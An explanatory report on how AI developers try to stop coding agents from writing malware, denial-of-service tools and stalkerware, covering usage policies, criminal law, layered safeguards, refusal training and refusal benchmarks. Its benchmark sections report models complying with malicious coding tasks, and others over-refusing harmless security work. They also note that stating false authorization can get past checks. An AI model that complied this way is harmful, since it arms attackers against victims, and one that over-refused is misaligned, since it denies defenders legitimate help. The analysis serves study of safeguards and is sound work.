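# Malware, Denial-of-Service Tools and Covert Monitoring Software: How AI Developers Try to Stop Coding Agents from Writing Them

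## Coding agents and the three kinds of harmful code

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit files, run commands and test its own code while it works on a task. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and keep old software running. These agents can also write software that hurts people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets out what customers may do with its models, bans malware, denial-of-service tools and covert monitoring software, among other things. Malware damages, hijacks or steals from a computer against its owner's wishes. A denial-of-service tool makes a website or network unusable by overwhelming it. Covert monitoring software records a person's messages, location or activity without their consent.

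These bans are difficult to apply because security researchers, website engineers, employers and parents all have lawful uses for programs that work in much the same way. The agent, or the company behind it, has to respond to a request for code without knowing much about who is asking. Harm that an agent does unasked, such as deleting a customer database while tidying up a folder, is outside the scope of this report.

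### What a coding agent does

Every coding agent is built on a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Without tools, the model can describe a fix but cannot apply it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that tools let the model act. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then uses the result to choose the next step.

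Suppose a programmer maintains a hotel's booking system, and the system's tests have begun to fail. (A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result against the correct answer.) The programmer types only "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, and finds that the system charges one night too few for a stay over 29 February. It searches the project for the files that deal with dates, reads them, edits the faulty line, and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent repeats the process, starting from the new error message.

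Claude Code works in what Anthropic calls the agentic loop, in which it gathers context, takes action, verifies the result and repeats. It can chain dozens of these actions together and run any command the user could type at the same terminal. It can also read the whole project, while older programming assistants could read only the open file.

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command, and it saves a copy of each file first so that the user can undo the change. These precautions protect users from the agent's mistakes, but they do little to stop a user who wants malware, since that user is the one approving the actions.

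A coding agent can give a wrongdoer more help than a chatbot that only prints code. First drafts of programs often fail because of a missing component, a wrong setting or a coding mistake. The chatbot's user has to set up the program, run it, interpret the error and come back with a useful question, and someone who cannot program may get stuck at the first error message. A coding agent does that work itself and can continue until the program runs, even if the user doesn't understand the code. A skilled attacker gains less ability than someone who cannot program, but saves hours of labor.

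An agent can also use the program once it is written. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a supplement to the main rules, therefore covers what agents do as well as the code they write. It forbids customers from using agents to install malware or monitoring software without the system owner's permission, to flood servers with traffic, or to track people's movements and online activity without notice or consent.

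It is harder to determine how much the loop adds in practice. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) lists malware creation and cyber attacks among the risks of agentic tools but does not measure the effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives numbers for a slightly different question. On capture-the-flag challenges, where the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, its models' score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Hacking skill improved very quickly, but these scores don't show how much of the gain came from the ability to run and debug code and how much came from a better model.

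### Harmful programs and their lawful counterparts

Malware is the broadest of the three categories, and its varieties differ in what the attacker wants. Ransomware locks the victim's files and demands payment to release them. A wiper destroys data without offering to restore it. An information stealer collects passwords, payment details and similar records and sends them to the attacker. A remote-access trojan poses as something harmless and gives an outsider control of the machine. Spyware secretly reports what the user does.

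The damage can extend beyond the computer. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for the US Congress, describes the May 2021 ransomware attack that led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut down its network temporarily. The shutdown affected gasoline supplies and prices, and the company reportedly paid more than $4 million in ransom in Bitcoin.

Security researchers have to handle malware to defend against it. Malware analysts run captured samples on isolated machines, observe their behavior and write rules so that antivirus programs can recognize them. They also write small programs that imitate one behavior of a known attack, to check that a company's security systems detect it. A request for help with either task can look much like a request for help writing actual malware.

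Denial-of-service tools attack availability. They send a website far more requests than it can answer at once, which leaves ordinary visitors waiting or shut out. The attacker doesn't need to steal or alter anything. If the traffic comes from many machines at once, it is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The machines often belong to a botnet, which Berris defines as a network of compromised computers that criminals use for various crimes, usually without the owners' knowledge. Someone has to infect those computers before they can send attack traffic, so a request for botnet software counts as a request for both malware and a denial-of-service tool.

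Load testing is the lawful counterpart to a denial-of-service attack. Before a big sale, an online shop's engineers send artificial traffic to their own site to see when pages slow down or fail, so they can add capacity in time.

Covert monitoring software harms a person more than a machine. It may copy text messages, log calls, track a phone's location or take screenshots, and it hides itself. It is usually called stalkerware when the target is a partner or family member. Stalkerware overlaps technically with spyware, but the person who installs it often has the phone in hand, knows the passcode and may even have paid for the device, so ownership alone does not determine whether the monitoring is legitimate.

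Device management software and parental controls are ordinary products that do similar things openly. Employers use device management software to update company phones and laptops, find lost ones and erase their contents, and they tell staff about it. Parental controls let a parent limit or review what a child does online. A visible icon, a notice and an honest description largely distinguish these products from stalkerware. Anthropic likewise exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as in a consumer app where the user has opted in.

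Security workers call knowledge or software dual-use when it is useful to both attackers and defenders. OpenAI concedes that offensive and defensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques." A ban on the knowledge would therefore restrict defenders too.

### The same code for two customers

An engineer who runs an online shop's website might ask an agent for a program that requests pages from the site, a few more each minute, and records how long each page takes to load. This is routine load testing, and the engineer has the owner's permission to do it.

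A second person asks for the same program, but with a rival shop's web address, and wants to run it on the morning of the rival's sale. The two programs might differ by a single line. In many countries the second person is preparing a crime, because the rival never agreed to the test and the person aims to keep its customers out.

For monitoring software, the equivalent test is consent rather than authorization. A program that reports a phone's location every ten minutes is ordinary on a courier's work phone if the courier knows about it and has agreed to it. The same program is stalkerware if someone runs it on a former girlfriend's phone without her knowledge.

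An agent may find hints about whether a request is legitimate. The engineer's project folder probably holds the shop's own code, and a request to hide an app's icon from the person carrying the phone is a bad sign. But the deciding facts are not in the code, and a user can lie about them. Anthropic's rules reflect this. They ban a list of hacking activities but make an exception for security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or operates, or with the owner's authorization.

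### How criminal law treats the making of such tools

Legislators faced this problem long before coding agents existed, and they too relied on facts outside the code, above all the maker's intent.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its central provision on malware, printed in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Protected computers include any used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers nearly everything online. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so a denial-of-service attack counts even if it leaves every file intact. A first offense can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, such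 as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Prosecutors must therefore prove two mental states. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, the defendant must have knowingly caused the transmission and, as a result, intentionally impaired the computer without authorization. Under this wording, a person who writes ransomware and leaves it on a disk has not yet committed the main offense. A prosecutor would have to show an attempt or a conspiracy, which the Act also punishes.

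The gap matters most for people who make tools for others. Triana (2018), in *Is Selling Malware a Federal Crime?*, argues that the provision fits the malware trade poorly, although the Justice Department has used it against sellers. Some malware, plausibly including a program that copies passwords without changing anything, does not cause "damage" as the Act defines it. A seller who doesn't care what the buyer does with the malware may also lack the required intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* finds similar uncertainty over botnets. The Act prohibits creating one, but it is unclear whether selling or renting one out is a crime. For covert monitoring, prosecutors may use other statutes, such as the Wiretap Act, which Berris says might cover unlawful access to emails and texts.

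The Budapest Convention, a 2001 international treaty on cybercrime, covers making harmful programs as well as using them. Its text, in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), requires member states to outlaw illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data and interference with systems, which together cover the harms of all three categories. Article 6 also requires states to make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" one of those offenses, if the person intends someone to use it that way.

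According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the word "primarily" was a compromise between covering only programs built exclusively for crime and covering every program and letting intent alone decide. The drafters debated the narrower option at length but rejected it because prosecutors would almost never be able to prove that a program was built exclusively for crime. Under the test they adopted, the program must objectively be mainly a criminal tool, and its maker must directly intend a criminal use. The drafters expected the objective requirement to exclude most dual-use software by itself, and a further paragraph exempts tools for the authorized testing or protection of a computer system.

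The scheme is careful but leaves a large gap, because a state may join the Convention and opt out of most of Article 6, as long as it still punishes the sale or distribution of passwords and access codes.

British law depends more heavily on the defendant's state of mind. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply any "article" while intending that someone use it to commit or assist a computer offense. An article can be any program or electronic data. It need not be mainly a criminal tool, so an ordinary load tester would qualify if its maker meant it for an attack. Suppliers can be convicted even without that intent if they believe a criminal use is likely. An indifferent seller who might escape the American statute could therefore be convicted in Britain, though the maximum sentence is two years.

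Section 3A contains no express exemption for authorized testing, and British security researchers have long complained that the Act as a whole exposes them to prosecution. The government has promised a statutory defense, but in May 2026 The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the planned version would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and only by accredited British nationals, about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would have to carry out the tests in person. Nobody had settled whether a test run by an AI agent would count, although much of the industry already uses such agents.

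### Five layers of defense

A court works out intent afterwards, from messages, payments and the choice of target. A coding agent has the request, whatever is in the project folder, and a few seconds. AI developers have responded by stacking several defenses, each of which catches some of what the others miss:

- Policy: the developer publishes rules on what customers may use its models for.
- Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline prohibited requests.
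- Classifiers: separate systems read the traffic to and from the model and decide whether to block it.
- Account monitoring: staff and software look for misuse across many conversations, and the developer warns or bans the customers responsible.
- Verified access: the developer loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and line of work it has checked.

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published in August, describes Anthropic's combination of rules, training, classifiers and account monitoring. Part of the monitoring summarizes individual exchanges and then examines the summaries together, because some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar arrangement and announced that it would add verified access for people working on cyber defense. It later piloted this access through *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which it calls "an identity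 and trust-based framework." Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program.

OpenAI wrote that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without badly hurting defensive work. Much of the difficulty is that either of the two customers with the same load tester can type "I own this website", and neither the model nor a classifier can tell from that sentence alone whether it is true. Checking identity and employment gives the developer firmer evidence about who is asking, but a properly vetted security tester can still point a tool at the wrong address.

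## How usage policies came to name these kinds of code, 2021 to October 2025

OpenAI wrote its earliest rules for developers who built products on its language models, and it also reviewed those products. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not allow apps for generating tweets and Instagram posts. In March it added detailed requirements for particular uses. In August, the month it opened Codex to outside developers, it added information on code generation. Codex was then a model that wrote code but could not run it.

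When OpenAI reviewed applications before launch, its staff could ask what a product was for. From October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval before launching, and on November 9 OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would instead monitor for violations, partly by automated means. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. Millions of people who had never dealt with a reviewer could now ask a model for code, and the written policy became the main place to find out what they were not supposed to ask for.

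In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on products and content into one policy. The March version prohibited malware generation, which it defined as producing code designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorized access to a computer system. The word "disrupt" covered denial-of-service tools, though the policy did not name them. The one-line entry made no exception for professional malware researchers.

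### Malware as a kind of fraud

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15 of that year, put malware under abusive or fraudulent content. It barred customers from generating content for "fraudulent activities, scams, phishing, or malware". (Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, usually with a fake message.) A copy of the Anthropic policy on Thomson Reuters' website is labeled "Version 1.4", so this was not the first version.

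Grouping malware with fraud made some sense at the time, because a chatbot's malware was text for the user to copy and paste, much like a phishing email. But plenty of malware, such as a wiper that destroys a company's records, involves no fraud or deception.

Two neighboring clauses filled some of the gap. One banned compromising security or gaining unauthorized access to computers and networks, and the other banned violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of any user, network or system. The second clause covered denial-of-service attacks because it mentioned availability, but it was less clear whether it covered someone who only wrote the tool for others to use. The policy's opening words, which forbade using the products "in connection with" any of the listed activities, were probably broad enough to include that person. Businesses that were unsure could email the company.

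Anthropic put a longer version into effect on June 6, 2024, and it was harder to use for these kinds of code. Malware stayed under fraud, but the ban now covered only "malware that can result in direct financial or psychological harm". Readers could take this wording to allow harmless test samples, but they might be unsure whether it banned spyware that steals research data, where any financial harm comes later and indirectly. The clauses on unauthorized access and availability moved to a section about privacy and identity, and attacks on power grids and water treatment plants got their own section. A customer looking for the rule on botnets had to consult all three sections, none of which was about ordinary computer security.

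The 2024 text also had no express exception for security testing. Its ban on "unauthorized" access implied that authorized access was acceptable, but the malware clause had no such qualifier. The policy let people try to bypass Claude's own restrictions if Anthropic had approved the project, but it had no equivalent provision for testers who had an employer's permission to attack the employer's network.

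### GitHub's 2021 rules

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, had already tried to write that sentence. In March 2021 it took down a researcher's demonstration code for attacking flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, because attackers were exploiting the same flaws at the time. Many security researchers objected, since publishing such code is an ordinary way to prove that a flaw is real and to test whether a repair works. The removal also looked bad because the code embarrassed GitHub's owner.

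GitHub proposed new rules in April, took public comments, and published the final version in June. The rules expressly allow dual-use security tools and research material on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They forbid using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. Users may therefore post a malware sample for others to study but may not use a GitHub page to deliver it to victims' computers. During an active attack, GitHub can restrict access to the material, and the owner can appeal.

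So GitHub looks mainly at what people are doing with the code and much less at what the code is. This suits a hosting service, because GitHub can often see that infected machines are fetching a file, and defenders as well as attackers can get whatever it hosts in public. An AI developer's model writes new code for one person, who can use it where the developer sees nothing, and defenders learn nothing from a private conversation. AI developers therefore have a stronger reason than GitHub to restrict the making of harmful code, but that is no reason for them to leave out the statement that research is welcome.

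### Anthropic's rewrite of September 2025

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic announced a usage policy, effective September 15, with a new section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. The company explained that over the previous year it had released its own agentic tools, Claude Code and Computer Use (which lets Claude operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard), and that its models powered many of the leading coding agents. It cited the misuse described in its first threat report, from March 2025, as evidence of the risks.

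Agents had also made the old wording a poor fit. A ban on generating "content" for malware works for a chatbot, which produces only content. An agent might scan a network, log in with a stolen password and install a program that somebody else wrote, all while producing hardly any text. Anthropic described the new section as a list of prohibited activities and added that it still supported work that strengthens security, such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

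According to the news report *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the section was titled "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems" and banned, among other things, finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, creating or distributing malware, and developing denial-of-service tools. Anthropic has since added "Without Authorization" to the title. The table below uses the wording in force since November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the revision that introduced this wording as mostly clarification.

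| Subject of the clause | Acts it bans | Does the clause itself mention authorization? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in systems, networks or applications | Discovering, exploiting | Yes |
| Access to systems and devices | Gaining access, raising one's own privileges | Yes |
| Tools that intercept communications or monitor devices | Creating, installing | Yes |
| Remote-access tools hidden beneath a system's normal security, for instance in firmware | Developing | Yes |
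| Automated tools that compromise many systems | Creating | Yes |
| Security controls such as logins and endpoint protection | Bypassing | Yes |
| Malware, ransomware and other malicious code | Creating, distributing | No |
| Denial-of-service attacks | Carrying out attacks, developing tools for them or for managing botnets | No |

Raising one's privileges means giving an ordinary user's account an administrator's powers. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device, and malicious code hidden there can survive even if the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls everything. Endpoint protection is the security software on individual laptops and servers.

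The malware clause bans making and distributing malware but not running it, though someone who runs it on a stranger's computer will normally break the clauses on access or security controls. The denial-of-service clause bans attacks and the development of tools but does not mention distribution, so its literal terms do not cover a person who asks an agent to set up a sales page for somebody else's attack tool. The policy's general ban on breaking the law would still apply in any country that punishes supplying such tools. The list opens with "This includes", so Anthropic can also object to things that are not on it.

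Of the eight clauses, only these two don't mention authorization, most likely because "malicious code" and "attack" already imply that it is missing. But malware analysts, with the approval of everyone involved, also write programs that they call malware.

An exemption for "security research, testing, or tool development" follows Anthropic's list. It covers legal work on the user's own systems, with the owner's permission, or within the scope of a bug bounty program (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) or a vulnerability disclosure policy (terms on which outsiders may look for flaws and report them, usually without pay). The exemption applies to the whole section, so the rules on malware and denial-of-service tools depend on authorization even though their own clauses don't mention it.

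Read literally, the exemption could cover somebody who writes ransomware on a personal laptop, because that person is developing a tool on a system they own. No sensible reviewer would accept this excuse, but the text rules it out only through the word "security" at the start of the phrase and the requirement to obey the law. In practice, the exemption depends on purpose as well as permission.

A second oddity is apparently left over from 2023. The policy's section on fraud still lists malware alongside scams and phishing, but the exemption covers only "this section", meaning the one on computer systems. Read very literally, the policy could allow an analyst's test sample under one heading and ban it under the other. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend this, and the wording poses little risk to an analyst who defrauds no one.

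The policy also distinguishes its rules from the automatic blocks Anthropic runs alongside them. Running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a customer may follow the rules and still not get the code.

### The guidance on agents

Anthropic published its help article on agents alongside the 2025 policy. The article's examples are illustrations, and Anthropic promises to add more as agents gain new abilities.

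The Anthropic article's focus on what agents do matters most when the agent writes no new code. If a user gives an agent a finished piece of malware and tells it to put the program on twenty office computers, the agent has not created malware, and it is debatable whether it has "distributed" any. The article's ban on unauthorized installation covers this case, since it applies to both malware and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that skip the normal login.

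The same line implies that installing malware can be legitimate. An antivirus company, for example, might infect its own isolated test machines.

The article's ban on flooding servers applies to traffic meant "to disrupt services", so it does not cover ordinary load testing. The ban is listed under "scaled abuse", along with spamming crisis helplines and rigging online polls.

Other parts are drafted less carefully. One example bans commands that "attempt privilege escalation or system exploitation", and the only limit on the ban is the section's heading, which refers to unauthorized access. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report how they did it, routinely run such commands. To show that their work is allowed, they have to rely on the heading or on the main policy's exemption.

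### OpenAI's general phrase

OpenAI, by contrast, made its policy less specific. In January 2024 it replaced its list of disallowed uses with a shorter set of universal rules, dropping the entry on malware but keeping a ban on unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system. On October 29, 2025, six weeks after Anthropic's detailed section took effect, OpenAI brought all its products under a single set of rules and changed the wording again.

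OpenAI's policy of that date forbids "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", which includes "malicious or abusive cyber activity". The same item also covers attempts to infringe intellectual property. The policy does not mention malware, ransomware, botnets or denial-of-service attacks.

Two parts of this phrase have most of the same effect as Anthropic's clauses and exemption. The word "another's" leaves people free to test their own systems. "Malicious or abusive" makes the rule depend on purpose, so a defender who writes a malware sample for a lab presumably does not break it.

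OpenAI's policy fits hired testers less well. A penetration tester works on someone else's system, and a successful test compromises it. The client's consent makes the work legitimate, but the policy doesn't mention consent to security testing, so the tester has to argue that authorized work is neither malicious nor abusive. That argument is surely right, but Anthropic's customers can instead point to a line in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's list separately bans "unsolicited safety testing" without explaining the term. A researcher working under a bug bounty could argue that the bounty is a solicitation.

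OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20 of that year, keeps the phrase word for word, although the company rewrote several other parts of the document.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, in the version dated December 2024, is somewhere in between. It forbids compromising the security of Google's or other people's services, and under that heading it lists malware in one item with spam and phishing, much as Anthropic's 2023 policy listed malware with scams and phishing. Another item in Google's policy covers disrupting infrastructure or services, which includes denial-of-service attacks. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A security researcher could rely on this clause, but it leaves the decision to Google and doesn't mention permission from a system's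 owner.

The acceptable use policy that xAI issued in January 2025 sets even broader duties. Users must act safely and responsibly, comply with the law, avoid harming people and respect the product's guardrails. Asking xAI's Grok models for ransomware plainly violates these rules, but they give less guidance to someone building a defensive tool.

### Two requests under both kinds of policy

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent for a load-testing script that sends a rising number of requests to the company's online shop. Under Anthropic's current policy, the script is not a tool for a denial-of-service attack, because no attack is planned. Even if that were in doubt, the policy's exemption covers testing on systems that the user owns "or operates". The words "or operates" are useful because most online shops rent their servers, so the engineer operates the site without owning the machines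 it runs on.

OpenAI's policy allows the script because the shop is not another's system in any ordinary sense and the test is not malicious. If the engineer swaps in a rival's web address, both policies forbid it. For this request, it makes no difference whether a policy uses a list or a general phrase.

The list can even mislead reviewers. A serious load test may need traffic from a few hundred rented machines, with a central program to start and stop them. This superficially resembles a system for managing a botnet, which the denial-of-service clause names, but the engineer has rented the machines, not hijacked them. A reviewer working quickly down a list of banned items might see "botnet" and miss that difference.

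A ransomware simulator is more awkward. Imagine that an insurance company wants one for a staff training day. In the simplest version, the program only puts a fake ransom notice on the screen, and employees practice unplugging the network cable and calling the right number. This is a picture with some text on it, and neither policy has anything to say against it. (Under Anthropic's 2024 wording, a pedant might have raised the "psychological harm" to the employees.)

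Now suppose the insurer's technicians also want to practice restoring data, so the simulator has to lock dummy files in a folder set up for the exercise. The program now does, on a small scale, what ransomware does. Anthropic's malware clause explicitly bans creating ransomware and doesn't mention permission, so the insurer needs the exemption. The exemption covers research, testing and tool development. It doesn't list training, but the insurer should qualify because it owns the computers and is developing a security tool.

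Under OpenAI's wording, nobody has to decide whether a simulator counts as ransomware. The request is acceptable because the insurer is not acting maliciously or damaging someone else's system. This route is quicker, but it gives a nervous reviewer no specific sentence to rely on, and the insurer's lawyers have none either if the agent declines or the account comes under suspicion.

The general phrase is harder to apply to a person who writes real ransomware to sell but never attacks anyone. Anthropic's clause covers this case with the word "create". OpenAI's main ban concerns destroying, compromising or breaching a system, and no system has been harmed when the author makes the request. A reviewer would have to treat the writing itself as malicious cyber activity or rely on the ban on illicit activities, and either would be reasonable. The two policies differ in much the same way as the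 American computer crime statute, which centers on damage and is hard to apply to sellers, and the Budapest Convention, which also covers production.

### The case for a list and the case for a principle

Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics, argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write, while standards take more work each time somebody applies them. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice for conduct that comes up often. Requests for security-related code do, which favors Anthropic's approach, at least for the common cases.

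The most obvious benefit of a list is that people can check a plan against it before they start. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German-language guide for teams that build products on Claude, Cornelißen (2026) warns that once a rule is explicit, a customer or the company's own legal department can hold the team to it. Explicit rules can also help the team. For example, a security firm can show a hesitant client the exemption for authorized testing.

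A list should also make decisions more consistent. The people who review accounts, write training examples for the model and tune the classifiers can all work from the same items, and two reviewers who see the same botnet program are more likely to agree if the policy mentions botnets. This is plausible, but the policies include no data on reviewer disagreement to support it.

Anthropic's own experience supports both sides. In the August 2025 update that added the computer section, the company replaced its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting, because users had said the blanket ban was blocking policy research and civic education. Its rules on law enforcement, by contrast, had accumulated so many exceptions that, as Anthropic conceded, it was sometimes difficult to tell which uses the policy permitted. The company simplified the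 wording of those rules without changing what they allowed.

Lists can miss new kinds of attack because criminals invent them faster than companies revise their policies, and Anthropic revises its policy about once a year. OpenAI's phrase covers a new kind of malicious attack as soon as it appears. This advantage is limited in practice because Anthropic presents its lists as incomplete and also bans illegal activity in general.

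The better argument for a general principle over a list is that it leaves room for judgment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an October threat report, places a meaningful share of the activity it tracks in a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Its examples include translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. A list could not usefully ban modifying code, because the surrounding pattern of activity is what reveals abuse. A policy against malicious activity in general lets staff act on that pattern without first finding a clause that names the specific request.

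The same flexibility can hurt an honest customer, who doesn't know which parts of the context will count or how a reviewer will read them. OpenAI reduces this problem a little by allowing appeals and promising to revise rules that prove "overly restrictive". It also describes its usage policies as one part of a wider system of safeguards, so it could still give the model or staff more detailed instructions than a short phrase in the policy provides.

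OpenAI is willing to write detailed rules. The 2026 version of its policy spells out how customers may not use its models' output to train competing models, down to labels, rankings and scoring guides. OpenAI has not written a similar list for malware or denial-of-service tools.

For people who do security work, the exemption at the end of Anthropic's section is probably more useful than the eight bans before it. Nearly everyone already knows that ransomware is forbidden, but a tester with a signed contract benefits from written confirmation that the work is allowed. OpenAI could add such a confirmation to its general phrase without writing a list of bans.

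## Training models to refuse, and testing whether they do, 2023 to 2026

A usage policy does little to deter someone who wants ransomware, so developers also use refusal training to teach the model to decline. A language model first learns to continue text from a large collection of documents, and at that stage it will continue a request for ransomware about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it to behave as they want an assistant to. In one common method, people or other models write suitable replies to prohibited requests, and training makes similar replies more likely. In another, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them against the developer's rules, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

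Either way, the model acquires a tendency to refuse, which is less dependable than a rule. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time. A model can also refuse legitimate requests, a fault known as over-refusal. For example, a model trained on many refusals that follow the word "ransomware" may refuse to help an analyst remove ransomware. A good test therefore needs both permitted and prohibited requests, preferably with several attempts at each.

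### The first public tests

In December 2023, Bhatt and colleagues at Meta published one of the first large tests, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. They asked seven models for help with many kinds of cyberattack and had another language model judge whether the answers would be useful to an attacker. The models complied with just over half of the requests. Models built for coding complied more often than general ones, perhaps because their developers had focused on getting the code right.

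This part of the test had no permitted requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on it. Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) corrected this by adding harmless requests that sound like attacks. Average compliance with the harmful requests was now 28%, partly because the paper tested newer models. Most models refused few of the harmless requests, but Code Llama 70B, one of Meta's own, refused about 70% of them.

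In *RMCBench*, which covers only malicious code, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models 473 prompts. Some described a malicious program in words, and others supplied malicious code to complete or translate. The models refused 40% of the descriptions but only 12% of the requests that came with code. That is a bad sign for coding agents, which nearly always start from existing code.

These tests all evaluated text, whereas *RedCode* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) let agents run commands inside isolated containers and gave them more than 4,000 risky tasks. The agents were more likely to refuse an operation that would damage the operating system than to refuse to run badly flawed code. In a separate set of 160 requests for harmful software, the more capable models wrote more effective programs, so a failure to refuse matters more as models improve.

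*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko and colleagues, tested agents with imitation tools on 110 malicious tasks in 11 areas, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. It scored both whether an agent refused and how much of the task it finished, which is sensible because an agent that agrees but fails does little damage. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%, with no attempt to trick either model. This gap between developers was evidently much larger than differences in skill could explain.

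Anyone can check a public test, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident, which makes its scores meaningless. The tests that AI companies write for their own system cards (the reports they publish with new models) use secret prompts, so outsiders have to trust the company's choice of questions and its grading.

### How OpenAI trained Codex to refuse malware

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) is the fullest public description of refusal training for a coding agent. It came out on May 16 with the Codex agent, which has the same name as OpenAI's 2021 model. The agent ran on codex-1, a version of the o3 model that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks.

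OpenAI's training of ChatGPT already covered harmful requests, such as how to make illegal drugs, and this carried over to related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell them. Malware was harder because it overlaps with dual-use work. OpenAI gives the example of low-level programming of the kernel, the core of an operating system, which antivirus software and some malware both require.

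The company therefore began by writing a more detailed policy on malware for the model to follow. A grader who has to mark thousands of replies needs more specific guidance than the general phrases in the company's usage policies, for example on how to treat a half-finished ransomware sample in a folder called "research".

OpenAI next built an automated system to generate training scenarios. Each could combine a prompt with pieces of code and a configured working environment. The code and environment matter because an agent's instructions may contain no hint of harm. "Fix the failing tests" is an innocent request in the hotel booking project, but it could also come from someone building a password stealer. An agent trained only on prompts would learn to look for signs of harm in the request rather than in the project itself.

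OpenAI then taught the model three kinds of response:

- It should refuse certain high-risk requests outright, such as one for a program to lock a stranger's files.
- For some requests it should give only context or defensive content. A person who asks about a known strain of ransomware might get an account of how it affected its victims and advice on protecting a network.
- It should help with dual-use work, without excessive refusal or hedging. The kernel engineer should simply get the code.

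The ransomware and kernel examples here are illustrations, since OpenAI describes the responses without giving any. The company added borderline cases and adversarial examples, which are requests written to confuse or persuade the model, so that the model would train on the cases it was most likely to get wrong.

OpenAI does not say which training algorithm it used for this step. The parent model, o3, learned its safety rules through the method described in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024). The model is first trained on examples in which the reasoning before an answer refers to the relevant safety policy. Then, in reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy rewards answers that comply with it. The model learns the policy's content and practices applying it, whereas older methods left it to infer the rules from thousands of labeled answers. This should help it handle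 unfamiliar requests, which malware authors often make.

### Codex's scores

In OpenAI's tests, codex-1 had a refusal rate of 0.97 on a large set of machine-generated malware tasks and 0.98 on a smaller "golden set" that the company's policy experts had written and selected. Its successor, GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI released in September 2025, scored 1.0 on the golden set.

These scores are high but hard to interpret. OpenAI does not give the number of cases in either set, so 0.98 could mean one failure in fifty or ten in five hundred. A model that declined every task would score 1.0 on both tests, and OpenAI reports no matching score for permitted requests, although it had trained the model to avoid excessive refusal.

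OpenAI says the machine-generated set includes ambiguous and dual-use prompts, yet the only measure it reports for the set is the refusal rate, labelled "higher is better". If some of those prompts deserved help, a model with a perfect score would have wrongly refused them. OpenAI may have counted only the prompts that its policy says to refuse, or counted a correct defensive answer as a refusal. Either would be reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI did either.

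Once a model scores 1.0, the test can also no longer measure improvement, only decline. If a later model also scores 1.0, that doesn't show whether it would better handle a request that the experts hadn't thought of. Later Codex models became much better at hacking, as their rising scores on capture-the-flag challenges showed, so a fixed set of malware prompts from early 2025 is less and less useful for predicting what such models might agree to do.

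Specializing in code may have made codex-1 slightly worse at refusing harmful requests outside coding. On OpenAI's standard refusal tests, it scored 0.97 for hateful content and 0.96 for one category of personal data, while o3 scored 1.0 on both. Both models scored 1.0 on requests for help with illicit activity. The gaps are small, but they fit a general worry that further training for one purpose can weaken refusals learned earlier.

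In addition to training the model, OpenAI launched Codex in a cloud container with no internet access while the model was in control. Codex therefore could not carry out a denial-of-service attack itself, but it could still write a tool for a user to copy and run. In June 2025, OpenAI let users turn on internet access, after which preventing attacks depended more on the model's judgment and the company's monitoring.

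### From refusing requests to limiting answers

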